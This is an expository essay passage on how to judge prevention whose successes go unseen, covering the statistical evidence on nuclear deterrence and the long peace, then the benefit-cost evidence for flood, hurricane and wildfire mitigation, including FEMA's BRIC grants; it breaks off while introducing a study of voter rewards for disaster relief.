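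## Nuclear deterrence and the absence of nuclear war

Nobody can test nuclear deterrence in advance the way engineers tested computers for the Y2K bug. Deterrence means keeping rivals from acting by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. A nuclear-armed state does this by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it or, in *extended deterrence*, its allies.

*General deterrence* keeps a rival from making a challenge. If a rival does make one, for example by massing troops on an ally's border, the defender can still try *immediate deterrence*, which means threatening war to make the rival back down. As Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) put it, general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis erupts. Evaluators can study crises and the threats made during them, but they cannot count the challenges that leaders never made.

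### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. For those 81 years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, the same as for nuclear terrorism, so the record alone cannot rule out an average of one nuclear war every 27 years.

The record also gives little evidence about which lower rate is right. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 44%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, although the risk is ten times smaller. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up only 68% confident in the lower one.

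These figures are based on the assumption that every year is equally dangerous, but 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than most. They also describe the risk in a world with nuclear deterrence. An evaluator needs to compare that risk with the risk of war in a world without it, so researchers have studied more frequent events, such as international crises and ordinary wars.

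### Did 34 threats succeed, or two?

*What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the target and the local military balance favored the defender. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. Huth and Russett later revised the list to 58 cases and counted 34 successes, or 59%.

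Lebow and Stein (1990) examined the same history in *Deterrence* and reached a very different result. Both teams' figures come from Fearon's review of the dispute, *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002).

| | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 58 | 10 |
| Successes | 34 | At most 2 |
| Evidence that a state meant to attack | Threats, mobilizations and troop movements | Documents and context showing that leaders seriously intended it |

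The teams agreed that immediate deterrence succeeds when a state considers attacking, a defender threatens to respond, and the threat persuades the first state to hold back. They disagreed about how to tell whether a state had seriously considered attacking, which matters because a threat cannot prevent an attack that was never coming. Lebow and Stein dropped the 1911 crisis over Morocco because they thought Germany had never seriously considered attacking France. They also dropped a 1947 crisis because they found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey, and one from 1961 because Iraq's threat to Kuwait was probably a bluff.

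Huth and Russett agreed that intentions mattered, but objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging them. A historian who knows that Germany did not attack in 1911 may easily conclude that it never meant to. Rules based on visible behavior avoid this problem, but they count bluffs as real threats, which inflates the number of successes.

One of the two successes Lebow and Stein identified is also doubtful. In 1964 the United States persuaded Turkey not to invade Cyprus, but Huth and Russett pointed out that the United States had threatened to cut off economic aid, not to use force.

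Fearon added that neither team could handle crises that end in a bargain. Suppose a defender threatens war, then presses its ally to give up some territory, and the challenger accepts. The threat may have prevented an invasion or a much larger concession, yet the challenger still gained by threatening force. For such cases, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* adds compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. It uses a new list of cases from 1895 to 1985.

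Even a perfect list of crises would provide little evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons. Many of the crises took place before 1945, and a threat can succeed in a nuclear crisis for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

### Why crises are a misleading sample

Fearon thought both teams had missed a selection effect. Leaders who make a threat and then back down usually suffer politically at home. A state with only a mild interest in a territory will therefore avoid a challenge if it expects the defender to fight. The states that challenge a firm defender tend to be those that want the territory badly enough to risk a war.

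Burglar alarms create a similar pattern. Most burglars who see an alarm sign walk past, and many of those who break in anyway know how to deal with alarms. Someone who studied only break-ins would conclude that alarms rarely drive burglars away.

Suppose 100 states might challenge a great power's ally. Eighty are opportunists, who will back down if the great power threatens war. The other 20 are determined, and will attack once they have made a challenge. If the great power's commitment to its ally looks weak, 60 opportunists and all 20 determined states make a challenge. If it looks strong, only 5 opportunists and 10 determined states do.

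| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| States that make no challenge | 20 | 85 |
| Challengers that back down | 60 | 5 |
| Challengers that attack | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate of threats made in a crisis | 75% | 33% |

The strong commitment halves the number of attacks, but its threats succeed in only a third of crises. An evaluator who looked only at crises would recommend the weak commitment.

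This argument can explain much of the dispute. Lebow and Stein kept only cases in which both sides clearly meant to fight, so they selected the challengers who were hardest to deter. They thought the low success rate showed that leaders in crises ignore threats for psychological reasons, but the rate could be just as low if leaders were rational. The argument may also explain why Huth and Russett found no benefit from alliances. Alliances may have most of their effect before a crisis starts, by discouraging opportunists.

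Fearon illustrated the argument with two German decisions. In the crisis of July 1914, the German chancellor thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, and he accepted that risk. Russia's mobilization convinced the Germans that it would fight but did not stop them. In 1903, Germany was using gunships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, and German diplomats had not expected the United States to resist. Germany agreed to arbitration when the United States assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, although historians doubt that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

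These cases fit the argument well, but Fearon chose them as illustrations, and both took place long before nuclear weapons existed. The argument also doesn't establish that general deterrence works, because crises would be just as rare if few states wanted to attack in the first place.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, tried to correct for two such selection effects in all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. But nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, which is closer to what general deterrence is supposed to influence.

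### Comparing pairs of states

Another approach is to compare pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons with pairs that do not. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one had them. It also found support for the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that two nuclear rivals avoid full-scale war but take more risks in smaller clashes because neither expects the other to escalate.

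Bell and Miller (2015) reported in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that the earlier work implied pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In a 2013 article on their reanalysis, they wrote that a computational error had exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

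The raw numbers show why such different results are possible. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, tabulated Rauchhaus's data, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year:

- There were no wars in 805 observations of nuclear pairs.
- There were 62 wars in 454,814 other observations.

If nuclear pairs had fought at the same rate as the others, we would expect 805 × 62/454,814, or about 0.11 wars. The chance of seeing none would be about 90%, compared with 100% if nuclear weapons made war impossible. The absence of war is thus only about 1.1 times as likely if the weapons are perfectly effective as if they have no effect.

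Zeros also complicate statistical modeling. When one group has no events, a model can always fit the data better by assuming a larger protective effect, so there is no finite best estimate. Beiser-McGrath showed that a common remedy, which in simple cases amounts to adding half a case to each cell of the table, makes nuclear pairs look several times *more* likely to fight.

A single real war would have a similar effect. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons. If we count Kargil as a war and add it to the 805 observations, nuclear pairs have about nine times the war rate of other pairs.

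The choice of comparison group matters even more. Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. If rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union, or India and Pakistan, would have had a 1% chance of war each year without nuclear weapons, about eight wars would be expected in 805 observations of such pairs, and zero wars would be strong evidence for deterrence. But many nuclear pairs are not rivals. Britain, France and the United States are allies, and Bell and Miller pointed out that most nuclear states are far apart and that conventional war between great powers is very destructive anyway. The result therefore depends on how often nuclear rivals would have fought without the weapons, which is what the comparison was meant to estimate.

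Bell and Miller allowed that nuclear weapons may still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. They found little sign of the stability-instability paradox, but did find more low-level conflict between nuclear states and states without nuclear weapons. They thought the most likely reason was that states take on wider interests after getting nuclear weapons, and so come into conflict with new opponents.

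In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argued that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If nuclear weapons move a war to someone else's territory, an evaluator who counts only direct wars will overstate the weapons' benefit.

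### Is the long peace distinguishable from chance?

There have been few large wars between states since the Second World War, and historians often call this period the "long peace." Before asking whether nuclear weapons caused it, we need to know whether it needs explaining. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this with data on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. It counted a war as "large" if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter.

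| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset's test assumed that nothing had changed since 1823. He kept the actual starting dates of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the list of actual war sizes, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as free of large wars as the one after 1940, so by this test the long peace is not unusual.

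This result follows partly from how much wars vary in deadliness. Most kill a few thousand soldiers, but the Second World War killed more than 16 million. When a handful of wars account for most of the deaths, long calm periods are common, and they are weak evidence of how bad the next large war will be. In Clauset's model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

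The 62% figure covers calm periods that begin at any time, which makes a match easier to find. A stricter test is whether the specific years from 1940 to 2003 were unusually calm. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would be about 10%. That is much lower than 62% but still above the conventional 5% threshold.

Clauset also calculated that large wars would have to continue at the postwar rate for about another 100 years after 2003 before the pattern became statistically distinguishable from chance. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes an estimate of 100 to 140 years from an earlier version of the analysis. Even if there were no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since led to a war well above Clauset's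 threshold for a large war.

The test's failure to detect a change does not show that nothing changed, because with so few large wars it could easily miss a moderate improvement. Clauset concluded only that any change cannot have been dramatic. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a richer model that accounted for who fought and where might reduce the 100 to 140 years. The data also cover all wars between states, so the test cannot show whether war between nuclear powers became less likely.

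Other researchers have found signs of a change. Spagat and van Weezel replied to Clauset in *On the Decline of War* (2018). According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), they could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. Another method searches for the year that best divides the record into two periods. One such analysis produced 1965, while *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) cites an estimate of 1950. Either date could fit an explanation based on nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and both superpowers had large missile forces by the mid-1960s. But many other things happened between 1945 and 1965, including the spread of alliances and the end of most colonial empires.

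The answer also depends on whether researchers adjust for population. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) found little evidence of a long peace in raw battle deaths, but did find evidence in deaths relative to population. The adjusted figure is the better measure of an average person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objected that this figure is a poor test of whether the causes of war have changed, because population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. Dividing by world population would imply that doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier.

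### Deterrence, other causes or luck

Even if the long peace is more than chance, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. Supporters of deterrence argue that nuclear weapons removed any hope of winning a war without heavy losses. The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1983 that war between America and Russia was very improbable because of their military deployments and the fear of nuclear escalation. This explanation has a clear mechanism. Leaders in 1914 expected a short war, but leaders whose capital could be destroyed within an hour would find it much harder to expect a short war with few losses.

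In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), John Mueller argued that the superpowers would probably have avoided a world war even without nuclear weapons. They remembered the Second World War, which killed some 50 million people. Both had emerged from it dominant in their own regions, so neither had a grievance worth another world war. Soviet ideology favored revolution and subversion over direct attack. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small conflict could easily grow into an intolerably destructive one, with or without nuclear weapons.

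One objection is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that most countries had learned from the first war, but that Germany and Japan still wanted new territory. After 1945, he argued, the only countries able to start a world war were victors satisfied with what they had.

Mueller also argued that American industry was itself a deterrent. During the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots. Stalin therefore knew that even if he conquered Western Europe, he could not stop the Americans from rearming and wearing him down. This is a good reason to doubt that Stalin would have attacked in 1948, but it is less convincing for the following four decades, when a different leader might have gambled that the Americans would give up.

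Weiner (2023) describes a third explanation, associated with Benoît Pelopidas. Many histories of nuclear accidents and misunderstandings imply that deterrence "fails safe," because safeguards work and leaders choose restraint. Pelopidas argues instead that luck prevented nuclear use. *The unbearable lightness of luck* adds that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

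The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Nautilus describes how the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to signal it to surface. Two of its three senior officers thought they were under attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the crisis to "plain dumb luck."

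Whether Arkhipov's veto was luck depends on what another officer would have done in his place. Requiring his agreement was a decent safeguard if nine in ten officers would have refused, but the world was extremely fortunate if only one in ten would have. Suppose there have been ten incidents this serious since 1945. The chance of getting through all ten was 35% if each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, and 90% if each had a 1% chance. Archives can reveal more incidents, but historians have no good way to measure how close each one came to nuclear use.

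The three explanations can all be partly true. Deterrence may have prevented deliberate attacks while the weapons created a risk of accidental war that, by luck, did not occur. An evaluation should therefore subtract the danger that nuclear weapons add from the danger they remove.

Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1% chance each year of a conventional world war that killed 50 million people, or an average of 500,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons remove this risk entirely, but that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. The weapons would then save lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war was below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The historical record is not enough to establish that the risk is that low, since it cannot rule out a rate 70 times higher.

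### When nobody is left to keep the record

The record is also subject to a form of *survivorship bias*. Someone who asks retired stunt pilots how dangerous their job was will hear only from those who lived. An investigator can look up the pilots' deaths elsewhere, but if a nuclear war killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record that people can read will show no such war.

If 1,000 planets each had a 3% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 each had a 0.1% risk, about 85 of the first group and 922 of the second would still have people after 81 years. Historians on all 1,007 surviving planets, including the 85 that had been very lucky, would find no record of such a war.

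Philosophers disagree about what these historians should conclude. On one view, survival is useful evidence. Since 92% of the surviving planets are safer ones, survivors should think they probably live on one of those. On another view, the historians could only have observed survival, so they learn nothing about the risk from it.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example counts against the second view. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed being shot dead. The comparison works best for people who were alive in 1945 and could have predicted that they might not survive. It is more disputable for people born later, who would never have existed if an early nuclear war had happened.

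The problem affects only catastrophes that leave very few survivors. Historians recorded the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in detail, and a war with a few nuclear weapons could leave billions of people alive to read about it. The 3.7% bound is therefore a reasonable guide to nuclear use in general. It is less reliable for a war that ends civilization, so analysts of that risk have more reason to rely on evidence such as near misses, the reliability of warning systems, and the effects of nuclear weapons on climate and food supplies.

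### Estimating the risk

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, proposed that several leading scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence should be expected to fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the proposal eventually led Congress to require a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed methods for estimating the risk but did not estimate it.

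The committee concluded that there was little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. It identified seven kinds of scenario, including accidents, unauthorized launches, escalation from a smaller war, and attacks based on false information. An estimate that leaves out a scenario understates the total risk.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* commonly breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. Suppose that nuclear powers have a serious crisis every 15 years, that 10% of these crises lead to fighting, and that 10% of the fighting leads to nuclear use. The risk would be 1/15 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.07% a year, which is one nuclear war every 1,500 years. If all three inputs were three times too low, the true figure would be one every 56 years, and if all three were three times too high, it would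 be one every 40,500 years. The historical record is compatible with all three figures.

The committee thought that risk analysis was often more useful for narrower questions, such as how well a detector at a border crossing picks up radiation, or which of two investments would reduce a risk more. Analysts can often answer these with tests and engineering data. For example, suppose tests show that one upgrade to a warning system prevents 60% of false alarms and another prevents 20%. If the upgrades cost the same and are otherwise equal, an official can choose the first without knowing whether a false alarm would start a war once a century or once in 10,000 years.

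The National Academies committee's second report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (Phase II), is publicly available only in an abbreviated version. The committee was asked to examine how the methods and assumptions of risk analysis affect US nuclear strategy. As with the first report, it was not asked to estimate the risk.

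## Disaster mitigation, where the disaster eventually comes

Floods, hurricanes and wildfires are much more common than nuclear wars, and they return to the same places. Wind, floods, earthquakes and fires cost the United States about $100 billion in an average year, according to *Mitigation Saves* (2020) by the congressionally chartered National Institute of Building Sciences. Because losses are so frequent, evaluators can estimate a base rate. They can often find a comparison group too, because a storm hits strong and weak houses on the same street. Strengthening one house also doesn't redirect a hurricane to another, whereas protecting one target can lead a hijacker to choose a different one.

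When Hurricane Ike hit Gilchrist, Texas, in 2008, one house survived because it stood as high as the building code required, while neighbors whose houses did not comply lost everything. One house is only an anecdote, but researchers can make the same comparison across thousands of houses. They can also model the damage that *mitigation* (work done in advance to limit a disaster's harm) should prevent.

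### How engineers value a raised house

Suppose a family is considering paying $60,000 to raise its house by several feet. An engineer first estimates the hazard, meaning how often floodwater will reach each depth. A damage model then converts each depth into a repair bill. The engineer does this for the house as it stands and again for the raised house.

| Flood | Yearly chance | Damage now | Damage if raised |
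|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4% | $40,000 | $0 |
| Medium | 1.5% | $90,000 | $0 |
| Deep | 0.5% | $180,000 | $60,000 |

Multiplying each chance by its damage and adding the results gives an average loss of $3,850 a year for the house as it stands and $300 if the family raises it. Raising the house therefore saves an average of $3,550 a year.

The last step is *discounting*. A dollar saved decades from now is worth less than a dollar today, which the family could invest in the meantime. If the yearly saving is *S*, the discount rate is *i* and the house lasts *n* years, the savings are worth today

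- S × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ] ÷ i.

At a 2% discount rate over 75 years, the savings are worth about $137,000, or $2.30 for each dollar spent (a *benefit-cost ratio* of 2.3). If only the discount rate changes, to 7%, the savings are worth about $50,000 and the family would lose money.

After a flood, an evaluator can use the actual water depth, rather than a predicted one, to calculate *losses avoided*, which are the modeled damage without the measure minus the damage that occurred with it. If a medium flood reaches the raised house, the losses avoided are $90,000. FEMA has added up such figures for projects that went through more than one storm.

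These studies can mislead if they cover only places where a disaster struck. A fair evaluation also has to include the houses that stayed dry. About 73% of houses like this one would not flood in five years, so the average saving is about $59,000 per flood but only about $18,000 per house over that period.

### Six dollars for every dollar

The institute's first *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* study, published in 2005, found that FEMA's mitigation grants saved $4 for every $1 spent, according to FMLink's *Learn the value in terms of property costs and lives saved*. The 2019 edition estimated that $27 billion in grants from three federal agencies since the mid-1990s would eventually save $160 billion, or about $6 per $1. It also covered building codes and private improvements. The table shows the dollars saved per dollar spent.

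| Hazard | Meeting recent codes | Building beyond the usual code | Improving existing private buildings | Federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Hurricane surge | | 7 | | |
| Wind | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Earthquake | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Wildfire | | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| All hazards | 11 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

These are modeled savings, most of which lie in the future, and they depend heavily on a few assumptions.

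The institute discounted the savings from grants at the government's cost of borrowing, and questioned whether the federal budget office's 7% rate made economic and ethical sense. If savings arrive evenly over 75 years, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% would cut a benefit-cost ratio of 6 to about 2.2. The 2018 interim edition used a building life of 75 years instead of 50, according to EESI's *It's Payback Time*. At 2%, the longer life alone raises the benefits by 23%.

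Wind grants cost $13.6 billion and produced an estimated $70 billion in benefits, but $62 billion of that was the value of avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The other $8 billion would not have covered the cost. Without the $62 billion, the benefit-cost ratio for all federal grants would fall from about 6 to 3.6. It would be wrong to ignore lives when judging a tornado shelter, but the "$6 saved" is not all cash.

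The institute estimated that improving 2.5 million homes in fire-prone areas would save $430 billion. It put the cost at $53 billion to $240 billion, depending on how much work each home needs, so the ratio of savings to cost could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The table uses the lower ratio.

The policy with the higher benefit-cost ratio is not always better. On the Texas coast, building new homes 2 feet above the required height saves about $20 per $1 spent, while building them 8 feet above it saves about $9. If each foot costs $1,000, the first 2 feet save about $40,000 and all 8 save about $73,000. The last 6 feet therefore save more than $5 per $1 spent and are still worth adding.

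The sponsors had an interest in the results. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the funders of earlier editions included FEMA, which awards many of the grants, and the International Code Council, which writes model building codes. Their interest is a good reason to check the models against real disasters.

### Florida's building code

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992, damaged four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The storm also exposed decades of poor construction. Florida responded with a strict statewide code for new homes, which became law in 2001.

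In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance payments to estimate the code's effect. They found that it reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%, saved $6 for each dollar of added building cost, and paid for itself in about eight years. A summary of an earlier version, with the same title, put the savings at $5 per dollar and the payback period at about ten years.

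The institute's model estimates that hurricane codes along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts save $10 per $1 spent. Avoided property damage accounts for $3.1 billion of the $5.6 billion in benefits, and the rest is savings on things such as living expenses and lost business. Avoided property damage alone saves $5.70 per $1, close to the Florida result. The match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different places and codes, but it is reassuring that claims from real storms did not produce a far lower figure.

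Attributing the whole 72% to the code is harder. The code covered every new home in Florida, so the state had no new homes without it for comparison. When the hurricanes of 2004 arrived, a home built in 2002 also had a newer roof than one built in 1990. Comparing homes built just before and just after the code reduces this problem. Simmons and colleagues also found lower losses where local governments carried out the code more thoroughly, which is hard to explain by roof age.

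The savings in dollars are less certain than the percentage. An eight-year payback means the code saves about an eighth of its cost each year, so saving $6 for each $1 of cost would take 48 years even without discounting. The insurance claims cover only 2001 to 2010. Several hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and 2005, and then none did until 2016, so an evaluator's choice of decade could greatly change the estimated savings.

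### Houses in the path of California's wildfires

California tightened its wildfire codes after a deadly fire in Oakland in 1991. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026) examined whether the codes helped homes survive, using data on damage to most of the US homes that wildfires had reached since 2000.

They compared homes by both year of construction and location. Newer homes might survive more often simply because builders had switched to better materials. Homes of the same age in places without the codes show how much survival would have improved anyway. This makes the comparison stronger than one between old and new homes in a single state.

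When a wildfire struck, homes built after 2008 under the statewide codes were 40% less likely to be destroyed than homes built in 1990, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022). This is a measured value of *r*, the risk reduction used in break-even analysis. Mueller and Stewart had to assume *r* when they judged homeland security spending.

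Baylis and Boomhower also found that the codes benefited neighboring homes, which makes sense because a burning house can ignite the one next door. An evaluator who only compared protected homes with their unprotected neighbors would understate the benefit. The same kind of comparison would overstate the benefit of security measures if attacks shifted from protected targets to unprotected ones.

Whether the codes are worth their cost depends on how often fires come, which the 40% figure does not measure. Suppose the code adds $10,000 to the price of a house that would cost $500,000 to replace, and lowers its chance of burning down in a wildfire from 40% to 24%. The code then saves an average of $80,000 per fire. At a 2% discount rate over 75 years, it breaks even if a wildfire reaches the house once every 310 years. At 7%, a wildfire would have to reach the house once every 114 years.

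The institute's model has a similar pattern. Complying with a model wildfire code paid off in only about 10,000 of the 47,870 census blocks it examined. The $4 in the table is the average for the blocks where it paid off, so a legislator could not use it to justify the same code for a whole state.

### Federal spending and hurricane damage

Grants may work less well than building codes if the money goes to poor projects. Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2017), in *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses*, related counties' hurricane losses to the amount FEMA had spent there. A 1% increase in annual spending on risk reduction and warning projects reduced damage by 0.21%, while the same increase in spending on recovery and cleanup reduced it by 0.12%.

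To compare these percentages with the institute's ratios, we have to convert them into dollars:

- savings per extra dollar = 0.21 × (hurricane damage ÷ mitigation spending).

If a county with $10 million in yearly damage spends $1 million on mitigation, another dollar saves about $2.10. The savings would reach the institute's $6 only if damage were about 29 times spending. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the institute also counted deaths, lost business and other hazards. If the 0.21% covers only one year's losses, a flood wall that lasts for decades would save more than the formula suggests.

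Per dollar, the gap between the effects of spending before and after a disaster may also be wider than the gap between 0.21 and 0.12, which are the effects of a 1 percent increase in spending. If a county spends $1 million on mitigation and $10 million on recovery, 1 percent is $10,000 of mitigation but $100,000 of recovery, so a dollar of mitigation reduces damage by 17.5 times as much as a dollar of recovery spending. Recovery spending also has other purposes, such as housing people and reopening roads.

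This evidence is weaker than the California study because grants often follow disasters. A county may receive money after a severe hurricane and then have an ordinary decade, as Connecticut had an ordinary year after its speeding crackdown. Accounting for the strength of each storm helps, but well-run counties may still be better at both winning grants and limiting damage, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. If the most exposed counties receive the most money, a simple comparison would instead understate the grants' benefit.

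### Chosen projects, rare disasters and new houses behind the levee

Even good evidence about past projects may not apply to the next one. GAO explains that federal rules allow FEMA to fund only projects that applicants have shown to be cost-effective. Choosing projects by their forecasts tends to favor those with optimistic forecasts. Suppose 100 proposed projects would each save $1 per $1 spent, but half are forecast to save $1.50 and half $0.50. The agency funds the first half and expects to save $1.50 per $1 spent, but it saves only $1.

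Success stories are even more selective. The institute reports that the brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its Los Angeles brewery just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, or about $180 for every $1 spent, but the brewery is famous because the earthquake came. At the other extreme, *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) describes a protective dune that returned only $0.65 per $1, judging by the higher prices buyers paid for the houses behind it.

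Rare disasters bring back the problem of missing events. Engineers can check a damage model against many insurance claims from shallow floods, but few from the deepest ones. The frequency of deep floods is also uncertain. If a river gauge has recorded none in 60 years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on their annual probability. Using 5% for the raised house instead of 0.5% would increase its ratio from 2.3 to 5.8, and using zero would reduce it to 1.9. Hydrologists can narrow this range with data from similar rivers, but earthquake engineers have a harder task because rare events cause so much of the damage they try to predict.

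Protection can also change where people build, which geographers call the *levee effect*. Suppose a levee lowers the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5% for 1,000 houses. The expected number of flooded houses falls from 20 a year to 5. If developers then build 4,000 more houses behind the levee, the expected number rises to 25, more than before the levee. The new houses are valuable to their residents, so the levee may still be worthwhile. But an evaluator who assumes that the number of houses stays at 1,000 will overstate the reduction in flood losses.

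Buyouts avoid this problem because the government removes the houses and leaves the land open. The institute estimated that removing older houses from floodplains would save more than $6 for every $1 spent, while raising existing houses would save about $2. Strict codes can discourage building in dangerous places by making each new house slightly more expensive, but they also make the houses safer, which may make those places seem safe enough to live in.

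### The cancellation of BRIC

In 2020 FEMA began a grant program called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), under a law Donald Trump signed in 2018. It pays for projects such as flood walls and stronger utilities before a disaster strikes. In its first four rounds, applicants asked for $15.7 billion and FEMA had $4.8 billion to offer, according to a 2026 Congressional Research Service report, *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)*.

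FEMA announced the end of BRIC on April 4, 2025, calling the program "wasteful and ineffective." According to Aoun Angueira (2026) in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*, the agency later said BRIC had become too bureaucratic under Joe Biden and had focused on "climate change" initiatives.

The complaint about bureaucracy had some basis. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion to local projects, but had paid out only $62 million and closed 37 of the grants, according to GAO figures reported in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money.

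Nobody could have known from experience whether the projects were effective. If 37 finished projects each protected against a flood with a 1% yearly chance, we would expect about one of them to face that flood in three years. The institute's figure of $6 saved per $1 spent does not measure their effectiveness either, because its study ended before BRIC began. The older grants are the best available guide, and they suggest that well-chosen projects would have saved more than they cost. They are not evidence that FEMA had chosen well, but they do not support the claim that the program was ineffective.

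Twenty states sued in July 2025. FEMA then told the court it had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise." In December a federal judge ruled the termination unlawful and blocked it, and in March 2026 he ordered FEMA to reopen applications. Later that month FEMA offered $1 billion, with a deadline of July 23. The new rules favor large infrastructure projects that are ready to build and end funding for planning and direct technical help, which small towns may need most. They also give extra points to new applicants and poor communities.

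The program therefore exists again, but the ruling doesn't require FEMA to fund any particular project or prevent it from replacing BRIC with something else. In late October 2026, FEMA announced $1.3 billion in disaster funding, including $400 million available to reduce flooding (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*). In November, CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026) described major projects still waiting for approval.

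*When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes a flood project in Highlands, a New Jersey borough of about 5,000 people. In 2024, the borough learned that it would receive $12 million toward the project's $16 million cost. FEMA canceled the grant program before any money arrived, and the borough began splitting the project into pieces it might be able to afford.

Delays like this could at least provide the comparison group that grant programs usually lack. About 700 applications, worth roughly $2.2 billion, were in FEMA's second stage of review without a decision. Some similar projects went ahead because FEMA had processed them a few months earlier. Researchers could match the two groups by hazard, cost and type of project, then compare their losses over the next decade. They would have to account for complicated projects taking longer to approve and for towns that found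 other money. FEMA could make the comparison much more reliable by recording the condition of both groups now, before the next floods.

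## Whether voters and managers reward prevention

Well-chosen mitigation projects probably save more than they cost, yet from 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether voters gave presidents a reason to spend this way.

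### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in about 3,100 counties, for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and emergency planning. They estimated

- vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share + error.

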